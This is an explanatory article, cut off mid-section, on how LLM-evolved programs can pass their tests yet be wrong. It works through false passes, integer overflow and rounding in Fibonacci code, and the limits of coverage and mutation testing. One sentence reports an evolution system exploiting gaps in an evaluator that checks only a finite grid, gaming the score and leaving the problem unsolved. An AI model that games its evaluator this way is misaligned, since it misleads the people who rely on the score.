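# Code that passes its tests but is wrong in general: overflow, edge cases and test coverage in LLM-evolved programs

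## What does it mean to pass the tests and still be wrong?

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Tests can reveal failures, but any finite number of them leaves most inputs untried, and a program that passes them all may still fail on one of the rest. This problem is as old as programming, but it matters more now that researchers use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to write thousands or even millions of candidate programs and keep those that score best on a set of tests. People don't read most of that code, so they rely largely on the score to judge whether a program is right.

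A program is correct only relative to a specification, which defines what the program should do on every valid input. For a function that averages a list of numbers, the specification might be to return the sum divided by the count, and to return 0 for an empty list. An input is valid if the specification requires correct behaviour on it, whether or not a test uses it, so the empty list is valid here. If the specification excluded the empty list, crashing on it would not be an error.

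A test suite is a finite set of inputs, each with a way to judge the program's output, called an oracle. For a program that averages a list of numbers, the oracle may be a stored answer (4 for the list 2, 4, 6), a second program that the tester trusts, or a general property, such as that the average is never below the smallest number or above the largest. Some oracles are much weaker than others. A program that always returned the smallest number would satisfy that last property. An oracle can also be wrong, for example when the stored answer contains a typo, and then passing the test shows little, even about that input.

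Suppose the suite holds three lists, [2, 4, 6], [5] and [10, 20], with the stored answers 4, 5 and 15. All of these Python functions pass:

```python
def average_a(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

def average_b(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) // len(xs)    # division that drops the fraction

def average_c(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    total, rest = 0, xs
    while rest:
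        total += rest[0]
        rest = rest[1:]          # copies the remainder of the list
    return total / len(xs)
```

A false pass is a program that passes the test suite but violates the specification on some valid input. `average_a` is a false pass because it divides by zero and crashes on the empty list. `average_b` handles the empty list but returns 1 for [1, 2], where the specification requires 1.5, so it is also a false pass. Formally, let V be the set of valid inputs and T the finite set of tested ones. A program p is a false pass if the oracle accepts p(t) for every t in T but p(v) violates the specification for at least one v in V.

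Of the two, `average_b` is usually worse. Somebody notices a crash, but a silent wrong value goes into the next calculation and may surface much later or never.

`average_c` returns the right average for every list, apart from rounding, but it is wasteful. Each iteration of the loop copies the rest of the list, which for n numbers adds up to n(n − 1)/2 copied entries. That is three for a list of three and about 500 billion for a list of a million. Being too slow or using too much memory counts as an error only if the specification limits time or memory. The specification above does not, so `average_c` meets it. If the specification also required a result within one second for any list of up to a million numbers, `average_c` would be a false pass too.

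Few specifications contain such a limit, so a tester may have to supply one. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing an older, human-written program with its evolved replacement. The tool runs both on the same valid input (a "workload" in the paper) and records the time and peak memory of each. If the old program takes time t and the new one takes t′, a time weakness exists when t′ > F·t, where F is a factor that the user sets. Memory has its own factor. A "correctness failure" is a crash or an invalid result on a workload that the older program handles. AIChilles also checks for a drop in solution quality, a category that does not apply to the average function. Many evolved programs schedule jobs or pack boxes, tasks where some answers are better than others but there is often no practical way to tell which one is right.

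Testing every valid input is impractical, even for a program that averages a list of numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ lists of exactly two 32-bit whole numbers, roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 585 years, before testing any longer lists.

### How a model and an evaluator evolve a program

An LLM-evolved program is produced by a loop in which a language model rewrites earlier candidates and the highest-scoring ones are kept. The scores come from the evaluator, code that runs each candidate on fixed inputs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compare this process to natural selection, with the model supplying variation and the evaluator measuring fitness.

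FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, set the pattern and is still the easiest example to follow step by step. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) start with an evaluator and a seed program, both written by the user. The seed can be trivial, such as a function that returns the same number for every input. It usually sits inside a skeleton of fixed code, and only the function that makes the important decisions evolves.

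In each round, the system picks two earlier programs from its archive, favouring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled as version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the header of a version 2, and the language model writes the body. The evaluator runs the new program on the chosen inputs and combines the results into one score, for example their mean. The system throws away any program that exceeds the time or memory limit or returns an invalid output, and adds the rest to the archive.

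The archive consists of separate populations called islands, which keep the search from settling too early on one idea. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

FunSearch's time and memory limits apply only to the inputs that the evaluator runs, so `average_c` would easily stay within them on three short lists. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the evaluator the "specification" of the problem. That is fair for some problems, but running an averaging function on three lists does not define what an average is. Because FunSearch selects programs by their scores, it can favour programs that fit the chosen inputs and little else when the evaluator differs from the intended specification.

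AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, runs the same loop on larger programs. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and its evaluator may run for hours, whereas FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the model proposes edits to them. The user can also arrange the tests as a cascade, so that only candidates that do well enough on easier tests go on to harder ones. This saves computing time but adds no inputs beyond those the user thought of.

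In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, who provide a baseline algorithm and their goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Anyone can also install OpenEvolve, an open-source system of similar design that works with many language models. Besides islands, OpenEvolve uses a grid that sorts programs by features such as code length and keeps the best one in each cell, a method called MAP-Elites.

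In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each on OpenEvolve and three other frameworks, then traced the best program of each run back to its seed. The median chain was six programs deep on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming tasks. Most of the remaining rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

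The evaluator can be very thin. The introductory example in OpenEvolve's documentation evolves a sorting function for 50 rounds on two test cases: [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3], and [5, 2, 8] should become [2, 5, 8]. Both lists have three entries, and neither contains a repeated number. A program that removes duplicates and then sorts would pass both tests, and would turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. The example is there to demonstrate the interface, and nobody should take it for a serious evaluator. Still, it is the template that a new user copies. (The same documentation offers a Fibonacci function as a seed, and that function has its own ways of going wrong on large inputs.)

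### Checking an output and trusting a program

How much this matters depends on how the program is used after the search. Sometimes people want only one output from the program, and they can check that output directly.

FunSearch's best-known result is of this kind. A cap set is a collection of points, here with eight coordinates that each equal 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. FunSearch produced a program that builds a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before in eight dimensions. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a checker only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and look up whether that third point is in the set, which a laptop can do almost instantly. If the program crashed in nine dimensions, the 512 points would still be a cap set. The result also needed only one successful run, so it doesn't matter that just four of 140 runs found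 a set of that size.

The same holds for AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 unit spheres in 11 dimensions, all touching a central sphere without overlapping, where the previous record was 592. Georgiev and colleagues call this approach "search mode". Each evolved program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to look for a good object, and is scored on the best one it finds. The researchers used search mode wherever they did not need a program that generalises.

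Checking an output does not close the gap between tests and specification if the check itself covers only a sample of cases. A condition such as "this function is never negative" applies to infinitely many points, and an evaluator that tests it on a finite grid will accept a function that is negative only between grid points. Georgiev and colleagues saw their system exploit flaws of this kind instead of solving the problem, and concluded that the evaluator needs careful design.

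Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. People will want to run this procedure on new matrices, and a finite check can show that it is correct for all of them, at least in exact arithmetic. The procedure amounts to a list of coefficients, and it is correct exactly when those coefficients reproduce a fixed table of 4,096 numbers. The evaluator rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the comparison can be exact. Very few programs allow a finite check to cover infinitely many inputs.

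In the other use, the evolved program itself is run on new inputs, so it mostly needs to be correct in general. FunSearch also produced a program of this kind, a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved the rule on generated problems of one size, then tested the finished rule on four standard sets of problems, three of which had more items per problem. On the set with the largest problems, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 4.94% for the common rule of choosing the fullest bin that still has room. These results are good evidence of how the rule performs on problems like those in the four sets, but weaker evidence of how it performs on others.

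Mathematicians sometimes want a construction that works for every n, not just for n = 11. Georgiev and colleagues call this use "generalizer mode" and score each program over a range of values. In one experiment, they looked for small Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in spaces built on a prime number p, and scored each candidate on many large primes. One resulting construction works in three dimensions for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Scores on finitely many primes could not prove this, so they had a second AI system, Deep Think, write proofs, and in one instance used a third, AlphaProof, to produce a computer-checkable version. In a related experiment, part of the gain over a published construction came from tricks that suit small primes, and testing over a range of values can overstate this kind of gain.

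Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule that ranks machines for incoming jobs in Google's data centres. They tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and after deployment it recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They describe its decisions as effectively correct by construction, because Google's scheduler, Borg, has already ruled out every machine that cannot run the job. A bad ranking can therefore waste capacity but cannot put a job on an unsuitable machine. However, the rule as printed divides by the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, so a job that requested no processor time would make it divide by zero, as an empty list does in `average_a`. This is an error only if Borg ever admits such a job.

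FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models, had no such safeguard, because AlphaEvolve was rewriting the code that does the calculation. Novikov and colleagues compared every proposed change with the original code on random inputs throughout the search. Human experts then reviewed the final version and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

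## Where does a Fibonacci function that passes its tests go wrong?

The Fibonacci sequence begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each later term is the sum of the two before it. Written as a function, F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, the numbering Nayuki uses in *Fast Fibonacci algorithms*. The specification fits on one line, so any program output that disagrees with it is easy to identify.

Suppose for now that every whole number n ≥ 0 is a valid input, and that the test suite holds eight inputs with stored answers:

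| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(n) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 55 | 6,765 | 832,040 |

This test suite looks decent, since it includes both starting values and reaches a six-digit answer. All five versions of the function in the Python code below pass it. The code uses NumPy, a numerical library with fixed-width integers like those of C and Java.

```python
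import numpy as np

def add_up(n, number):
    a, b = number(0), number(1)
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a

def fib_int32(n): return add_up(n, np.int32)   # signed 32-bit integers
def fib_int64(n): return add_up(n, np.int64)   # signed 64-bit integers
def fib_float(n): return add_up(n, float)      # 64-bit floats
def fib_exact(n): return add_up(n, int)        # unbounded integers

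def fib_closed(n):                             # rounded closed form
    root5 = 5 ** 0.5
    phi = (1 + root5) / 2
    return round(phi ** n / root5)
```

These versions are a hand-made illustration, and no search produced them. Four of them share the same loop and differ only in the type of number they add. The loop is right, and yet three of the four eventually return a wrong answer, as does the closed form:

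| Version | First wrong n | Value returned | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fib_int32` | 47 | −1,323,752,223 | 2,971,215,073 |
| `fib_int64` | 93 | −6,246,583,658,587,674,878 | 12,200,160,415,121,876,738 |
| `fib_float` | 79 | 14,472,334,024,676,220 | 14,472,334,024,676,221 |
| `fib_closed` | 71 | 308,061,521,170,130 | 308,061,521,170,129 |
| `fib_exact` | none | | |

### Integers that wrap around

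A signed 32-bit integer can hold whole numbers from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, which is 2,147,483,647. F(46) is 1,836,311,903 and fits. F(47) is 2,971,215,073 and does not. The addition keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the sum, and the highest of those bits serves as the sign, so the result comes out negative. The effect is the same as subtracting 2³²:

2,971,215,073 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,323,752,223

In *Java programming*, Beebe shows the same thing with three-bit integers, which run from −4 to 3. Adding 3 + 3 gives the bit pattern 110, which stands for −2. The largest signed 64-bit integer is 2⁶³ − 1, or 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. F(92) is below this limit, but F(93) is 12,200,160,415,121,876,738, which wraps around to −6,246,583,658,587,674,878 when 2⁶⁴ is subtracted.

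Several of Beebe's programs detect overflow by looping until a negative term appears. This works only when every term is checked in order, because an overflowed result can also be positive. At n = 48, `fib_int32` returns 512,559,680 instead of 4,807,526,976, and `fib_int64` also returns a wrong positive number at n = 94.

The first wrong n is predictable for any width. For large n, F(n) is very close to φⁿ/√5, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. Taking logarithms, F(n) stays below 2ᵏ as long as

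n < 1.44042k + 1.672

For k = 31 the bound is 46.3, and for k = 63 it is 92.4. Each extra bit adds about one and a half terms, so with a wider integer the overflow starts at a larger n but still happens. A version using 16-bit integers, whose largest value is 32,767, fails the eight tests because it returns −19,928 at n = 30. If the suite had stopped at n = 20, that version would have passed too.

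How the overflow appears to the user depends on the language. In Java, `int` and `long` wrap by definition, without an error, unless the programmer calls a checked method such as `Math.addExact`, which throws an exception. NumPy also wraps, and prints a warning for single values, as used here, but not for whole arrays. Python's own integers take as many bits as they need, so `fib_exact` never overflows.

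The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined. The compiled program often wraps in practice, but an optimising compiler may assume that overflow never happens and delete a check such as "stop when the sum turns negative", because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum. Overflow also starts one step earlier than it appears in the table, because the loop above always computes one term ahead. At n = 46, `fib_int32` overflows but still returns the right answer. NumPy prints its warning there, and the same loop in C already has undefined behaviour.

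Beebe implemented the sequence in 49 languages, with some help, and reported in 2008 that almost none of them detected integer overflow. Some newer languages do better (Swift stops the program by default), but a rewrite can easily change which overflow rules apply to a function. If a model translates `fib_exact` into C to make it faster, the loop looks the same line for line, but it is correct only up to n = 46 or n = 92 instead of for every n.

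### Floats that run out of digits

A 64-bit float keeps 53 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992. F(78) is 8,944,394,323,791,464, just below that limit. F(79) is 14,472,334,024,676,221. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ a float can hold only even whole numbers, so it can't represent F(79), which is odd. F(79) lies exactly halfway between two floats, and the usual rounding rule picks the one whose last of the 53 digits is 0, which is 14,472,334,024,676,220.

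Rounding can also make a calculation wrong when its inputs are all exact. MathWorks' *Fibonacci Matrices* (2012) describes a bug report about a matrix containing F(39), F(40) and F(41). MATLAB had computed all three exactly, since the largest is only 165,580,141. The matrix's determinant should be 1, but MATLAB returned 1.5249. The determinant is the difference between two products of about 10¹⁶, where neighbouring floats are 2 apart.

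The errors in `fib_float` are tiny compared with those of the integer versions. At n = 79 it is off by one part in 10¹⁶, whereas `fib_int32` at n = 47 has the wrong sign. If the specification allowed a relative error of one in a billion, `fib_float` would be correct through n = 1,476. F(1,476) is about 1.307 × 10³⁰⁸ and is the last Fibonacci number below the largest finite float. At n = 1,477 the addition gives infinity, and Python reports no error. If the specification doesn't mention a tolerance, though, the results must be exact, and `fib_float` first fails at n = 79.

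The closed form fails earlier, for a different reason. It comes from Binet's formula,

F(n) = (φⁿ − ψⁿ)/√5, where ψ = (1 − √5)/2 ≈ −0.618

Powers of ψ shrink towards zero, and the absolute value of ψⁿ/√5 is never more than about 0.447. Rounding φⁿ/√5 to the nearest whole number therefore gives F(n) for every n ≥ 0. This holds for exact real arithmetic, which `fib_closed` doesn't use. As Faifel explains in *Calculating Fibonacci numbers using the Binet formula without using floating point arithmetic*, φ is irrational, so a floating-point program has to replace it with a finite fraction.

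The size of the resulting error is easy to estimate. The 64-bit float nearest to φ is too large by about 3.36 parts in 10¹⁷. Raising it to the power n multiplies that relative error by n. The stored value of √5 is also slightly too large, by 4.86 parts in 10¹⁷, and dividing by it takes a little of the error back. Before the final rounding, the result exceeds φⁿ/√5 by roughly

F(n) × (3.36n − 4.86) × 10⁻¹⁷

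At n = 70 this error is 0.44, and rounding to the nearest whole number removes it. At n = 71 it is 0.72, so the result rounds up to the wrong number. The power and the division add their own rounding errors, but these are less than 0.1 and don't change either outcome.

On Stack Overflow, vach printed the true and computed values side by side in *n th fibonacci with binets formula not accurate after 70*. They match at n = 70, but at 71, 72 and 73 the computed values are too large by 1, 1 and 2, close to the 0.72, 1.18 and 1.94 estimated above. In another question, *rounding of big fibonacci numbers*, a programmer got the same wrong F(71) while adding up the even Fibonacci numbers for an exercise. That program passed four of its five tests and failed the one with a large input, so without that test it would have passed despite being wrong.

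GeeksforGeeks' *Find Nth Fibonacci Number using Binet's Formula* also puts the limit at n < 71, and adds that rounding down instead of to the nearest integer gives the right answer at 71 but not at 72. That fits the estimate, since rounding down removes an excess of 0.72 but not one of 1.18. Rounding down would be a poor repair for `fib_closed`, because at n = 1 φ/√5 is 0.72, which rounds down to 0, and the suite would reject the repaired version at its second test.

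The closed form goes wrong much sooner with 32-bit floats. In *errors in calculating fibonacci with binet s formula*, a forum user reports a version that is right at n = 30, 31 and 32 but returns 3,524,579 instead of 3,524,578 at n = 33. The suite above stops at n = 30, so it would miss this error.

The closed form also overflows. φⁿ exceeds the largest finite float at n = 1,475, before the division by √5 brings it back into range. Python raises an error there, so `fib_closed` crashes at n = 1,475 and n = 1,476, even though both Fibonacci numbers would fit in a float.

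Higher precision helps, but only if the function uses enough digits. Cook, in *Computing large Fibonacci numbers*, evaluates the closed form with a library that lets the user choose the number of digits. His function calculates how many digits the answer has and adds some spare ones, called guard digits. With two guard digits the last digit of F(10,000) is wrong, and F(1,000,000) needs five. The error grows roughly in proportion to n, so any fixed number of guard digits eventually becomes too small, although his default of 30 would be enough far beyond any n that a computer could handle. At n = 1,000,000, Cook's closed form took about 2 seconds, compared with about 11 for exact addition. An evaluator that rewards speed on large n would therefore push a search towards the closed form, and tests on small inputs would not reveal that it had slightly too few guard digits.

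### Negative, small and very deep inputs

If the specification covers only n ≥ 0, there are at least three reasonable ways to read it for negative n. Negative inputs may be invalid, so that the program can do anything; the program may have to raise an error; or the sequence may continue backwards by the same rule, which gives F(−1) = 1, F(−2) = −1 and F(−5) = 5. All five versions return 0 at n = −5, because the loop never runs and the closed form rounds 0.04 down. A Fibonacci function in OpenEvolve's documentation, which starts with `if n <= 1: return n`, returns −5. Both answers are wrong unless the program can do anything with negative inputs.

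Specifications also differ on how the sequence starts. Some people begin with 1, 1, 2 and call the first of these term 0, so their term n is F(n + 1). A program written to that convention fails the suite because it returns 1 at n = 0 and 2 at n = 2, where the stored answers are 0 and 1. A test at n = 1 would miss the difference, since both conventions give 1 there. It is worse if the tester copies the stored answers from a list that uses the other convention, because the suite then rejects every correct program and a search will evolve an incorrect one.

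Code that adds the previous two terms also can't compute the first terms of the sequence, which don't have two terms before them. After its search failed to find a Fibonacci program, *Genetic algorithms in Forth* (2018) presents one assembled by hand. That program works only for n ≥ 3, and smaller inputs need a separate branch.

A recursive Fibonacci function can be too slow for large n even when its arithmetic is exact. OpenEvolve's example uses Python's exact integers, but it calls itself twice to compute `fibonacci(n-1) + fibonacci(n-2)`. F(30) takes 2,692,537 calls, which is manageable, but the work grows by a factor of about 1.618 each time n increases by 1. Nayuki measured a Java version of the same method at 6 seconds for n = 40. At that rate, n = 60 would take about 25 hours, and n = 100 more than 600,000 years.

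At n = 1,000 the same function fails immediately with a recursion error, because the calls nest about n deep and Python's default limit is 1,000 nested calls. A version that stores and reuses earlier results is fast at n = 100, but it also nests about n deep and hits the same limit. A crash on a valid input is always an error, but whether slowness counts as one depends on the specification, as it did for `average_c`.

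Even `fib_exact` has an edge case when its result is printed. By default, recent versions of Python raise an error when converting an integer of more than 4,300 digits to text. `fib_exact` correctly returns F(20,578), which has 4,301 digits, but a program that then tries to print it crashes.

### Fibonacci programs that a search or a model produced

Long before language models wrote code, researchers used the Fibonacci sequence as an exercise for genetic programming, which evolves programs by random changes and recombination. In *AI Programmer*, Becker and Gottschlich (2017) evolved a program much like `fib_int32`, using a minimal language whose memory cells each hold one byte, a number from 0 to 255. After about six hours and 151,900 generations, they had a program that takes two starting values and prints the terms that follow, up to 233. They explain in a footnote that the output stops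 there because the next term, 377, doesn't fit in a byte. (A byte that wraps would show 121.) The program is correct for a specification that stops at 233, but by the mathematical definition of the sequence it is wrong from the fourteenth term on. Further evolution in that language wouldn't fix this unless it produced a program that stored a number across several cells.

In other experiments, it is unclear whether the search found the rule at all. In *Self Modifying Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Harding, Miller and Banzhaf (2009) evolved programs that alter their own code as they run, and applied the method to several sequence problems, including Fibonacci. Miller (2014) summarises the method's results in his tutorial slides, *Cartesian Genetic Programming*. For some problems, such as adding any number of binary inputs, he lists the evolved program's generality as mathematically provable.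 In a separate list, he describes the Fibonacci function as generating the first 10 numbers and being "probably general".

"Probably" is the right word, because ten correct terms don't prove that a program is correct in general. A polynomial of degree 9 passes through 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34, but its next value is 110, while the next Fibonacci number is 55. Such a polynomial is much more complicated than the rule "add the last two", so a search that favours short programs is unlikely to find it first. That is a reason to think Miller's guess is a good one, but it depends on how the search works and doesn't follow from the ten correct answers.

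Evolved programs that pass the tests can also be long. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved Fibonacci programs from addition, subtraction, multiplication, four small constants, the index, and an operation that looks up the program's own earlier answers. The score was the total error on the first 20 terms, from 1 to 6,765. With a population of 2,000 programs, only 1.3% of runs produced one that passed all 20 tests within 50 generations; with 50,000 programs, about 47% did. Langdon then continued ten runs for 1,000 generations, with no limit on program size, and selected one program from each. Five of the ten were right on all 20 terms. Although the Fibonacci function needs only one addition per term, these five programs ranged from 771 to 53,305 operations and inputs.

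Langdon wanted to learn how far a disturbance inside a program travels. He added 1 to the intermediate result at every point in each program, one point at a time, and checked whether any of the 20 answers changed. In the program of 53,305 parts, at least one answer changed for only 0.032% of the points, about 17. Replacing the intermediate result with a random 32-bit number gave the same percentage. In some runs, up to 23% of the disturbed multiplications overflowed, but when he added 1, none of that overflow reached the output.

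Langdon reads this as robustness, and for the 20 tested terms it is. It is less reassuring about the twenty-first term, because nearly all of that program could compute something else without affecting its score. Much of the inert code sits behind lookups that return a default value because the earlier answer they refer to does not exist. At a larger index the same lookup may become valid, and code that the 20 tests barely check could then affect the result. Even a program with exactly the right rule would fail at 2,971,215,073, because these programs also use signed 32-bit integers.

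A language model has seen the Fibonacci rule many times, so the search no longer has to find it. Kang and Yoo gave an early demonstration in *Towards Objective-Tailored Genetic Improvement Through Large Language Models* (2023). They wrote two deliberately wasteful Fibonacci functions in Python, one slow and one heavy on memory. Below each they put a comment announcing a fixed, efficient version, followed by the first line of a new function, and let OpenAI's code-davinci-002 complete it. Both completions made the intended improvement. One used a simple loop instead of code that took exponential time, and the other kept only two numbers in memory.

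Kang and Yoo judge all the model's versions correct, "as the Fibonacci calculation problem is well-known" and was doubtless in the training data. They report no test inputs. The code is correct for n ≥ 1, and Python's integers don't overflow. At n = 0, however, the fast version crashes because it returns a variable that it never set, and the memory-saving version returns 1. This matters only if 0 is a valid input, in which case both versions are wrong and the first test in the suite above would have shown it. The example is a brief illustration in a paper arguing that model-written code needs a verification step, and the behaviour at n = 0 supports that argument.

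OpenEvolve's Fibonacci example starts from the recursive function described above and runs 100 rounds of evolution. It scores each candidate with `benchmark_fib`, a function it calls but does not define, so users have to write their own. The obvious benchmark times the candidate at n = 30 and compares the result with 832,040. That benchmark will accept all five versions in this section.

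## Why does full code coverage miss these errors?

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests execute. Developers often use it to judge a test suite, and there are several ways to count it. Here is the 64-bit Fibonacci function again, with its loop written out:

```python
def fib_int64(n):
    a, b = np.int64(0), np.int64(1)
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

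Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. When n = 0, the function sets the starting values, skips the loop body and returns 0. When n = 10, it also runs the addition, so these two tests give 100% statement coverage.

Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of possible outcomes that the tests produce at the points where a program can go more than one way. This function has one such point, at the top of the loop, where it either runs the body or exits. The two tests produce both outcomes, so branch coverage is also 100%, but the function is wrong from n = 93 onward.

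Condition coverage requires each condition in a decision that contains "and" or "or" to be true at least once and false at least once. The loop has only one condition, so this adds nothing here. It would matter if a guard before the loop, `if n < 0 or n > 92`, raised an error. Tests at n = −1 and n = 10 take both branches of the guard, but condition coverage also requires a test above 92. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) describes a stricter form, modified condition coverage, which takes 2ᵏ tests for a decision with k conditions. The aviation standard DO-178B requires a similar form for the most critical aircraft software.

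Path coverage counts complete routes from the start of the function to its return. Each extra loop iteration makes a new path, so full path coverage of `fib_int64` would require testing every n. That would reveal the overflow, but no finite test suite can do it. The closed form, `fib_closed`, has no loop or branches, so a single test covers its only path, but the function is still wrong at n = 71.

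### Wrong values and missing code

The faulty line in `fib_int64` is the addition. At n = 10 it runs ten times, and the largest sum is 89. The 92nd sum is the first to overflow. A coverage tool records that the line ran, but not the numbers it added. Counting how often each line runs gives a little more information, and AIChilles uses such counts to guide its search. Coverage also doesn't depend on what a test checks. A test that calls `fib_int64(93)` without checking the result passes and still counts towards coverage.

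Coverage also can't reveal errors of omission, where necessary code was never written. `average_a`, which crashes on the empty list, consists of one statement, so the test [5] alone gives it 100% coverage. `average_b` checks for the empty list, but its statement coverage is lower, at 67%, because none of the three tests in that suite uses an empty list and its `return 0` never runs.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in Java, the guard `if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())`. Two tests, one with an empty string and one with a non-empty string, cover both branches without ever using null, Java's marker for a missing object. If the programmer had forgotten the null check, the same two tests would still give full branch coverage, even though the program would crash on null.

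### Boundary values

An older method for choosing test inputs is to divide them into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test at least one member of each. Boundary-value analysis adds inputs at and next to the edges of the classes, where mistakes such as writing `<` instead of `<=` show up.

The Fibonacci definition states F(0) and F(1) directly and gives every later term by addition. That suggests three classes of input (0, 1, and everything from 2 up) and boundary tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3, all of which `fib_int64` passes. But in this program the inputs from 2 up form two classes, 2 to 92 and 93 upwards, because of the limit of the machine type. The problem statement doesn't mention this boundary, and the only trace of it in the code is the name `np.int64`. To find it, a tester has to compare the size of the results with the largest number the type can hold.

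The boundary also moves when the program changes. Tests at 92 and 93 reject `fib_int64`, but a version with unsigned 64-bit integers, which go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, passes both and first fails at 94. When a search may change the type or the formula in any round, testing well beyond all of these limits is easier. One test at n = 1,000 would reject all four faulty versions from the previous section.

Tests written by language models also tend to miss boundaries that the code does not state explicitly. Shi and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 test files for 895 complex Java functions, and examined the inputs in the files that ran properly. The tests supplied both true and false in over 93% of applicable cases, but an empty value in only 38.8%, null in 34.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. The actual shares may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the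 value of 29.3% of the arguments.

GPT-5.4 covered null in 33% of cases when asked for tests directly and in 66% when it had to plan them first. But the study's eleven boundary categories do not include the largest value a type can hold, so a suite for the Fibonacci loop with tests at 0 and −1 would get a full score even if it never tested for overflow.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures a test suite by how many planted faults it detects. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, for example if the change turns `a + b` into `b + a`. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so researchers try to leave them out of the count.

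Three mutants of the loop show how this works:

| Change to the function | Result at n = 0 | Result at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 55 |
| `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 0 | −55 |
| `range(n)` becomes `range(n + 1)` | 1 | 89 |
| `b` starts at 0 instead of 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three mutants fail the test at n = 10, but some would pass with other inputs. The subtraction mutant returns the right answer for every odd n, and the mutant with the extra round returns the right answer at n = 1.

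The tests at 0 and 10 give a mutation score of 100% on these three mutants, but `fib_int64` still overflows. The score measures whether the tests detect changes to the program, and here the fault is in the original program. A mutant that replaced `np.int64` with `np.int32` would draw attention to the range of the type, since only a test at n ≥ 47 can kill it. However, common mutation tools change constants, operators and conditions or delete statements, and don't change number types. Even if a tool did produce this mutant, a tester could kill it with a test at n = 50 and never test n = 93, where the `np.int64` version first overflows.

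### How well these measures track fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. They took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines, and drew 31,000 random suites of fixed sizes from the developers' tests. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it detected.

Across suites of all sizes, coverage and the number of mutants killed were closely related, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. (A value of 1 would mean that ordering the suites by coverage also orders them by mutants killed.) But a larger suite usually has higher coverage and kills more mutants because it contains more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and for one program, Joda Time, it fell to about zero. It was generally low when the count included only mutants in lines that the suite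 ran, which is the comparison closest to the Fibonacci case. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative than statement coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes treated any mutant that survived the developers' complete test suite as equivalent to the original program. These mutants accounted for up to 35% of the total in one program. Their results therefore can't show how coverage relates to faults that the whole suite misses, which could easily include an overflow on large inputs.

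Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. They compared the developers' test suites with and without a test that reveals the bug, which gave 480 pairs of suites. Adding the revealing test raised statement coverage in 46% of the pairs. In the other 54%, the test ran only statements that the suite already covered, so a developer guided by statement coverage would have had no reason to write it. These programs had thorough suites, and in a poorly tested program more of the revealing tests would probably reach new code.

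The mutation score did better, rising in 75% of the pairs. For 95 of the 357 bugs, however, no test that exposed the bug killed any additional mutant. Just and colleagues concluded that stronger or new kinds of mutation could help with 32 of them, but saw no suitable kind for the other 63. Most of those 63 were wrong algorithms. One involved a missing null check, and four were numerical errors such as overflow. One of the four used `u * v == 0` to check whether u or v was zero, but with 32-bit integers the product also wraps to 0 when both are 65,536.

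### Tests that language models write

High coverage is easy for a model to reach on simple programs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, averaged the results of 12 models on two sets of Python code:

| | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 LeetCode programs | 92% | 82% | 50% |
| 3,909 complex real-world functions | 45% | 30% | 40% |

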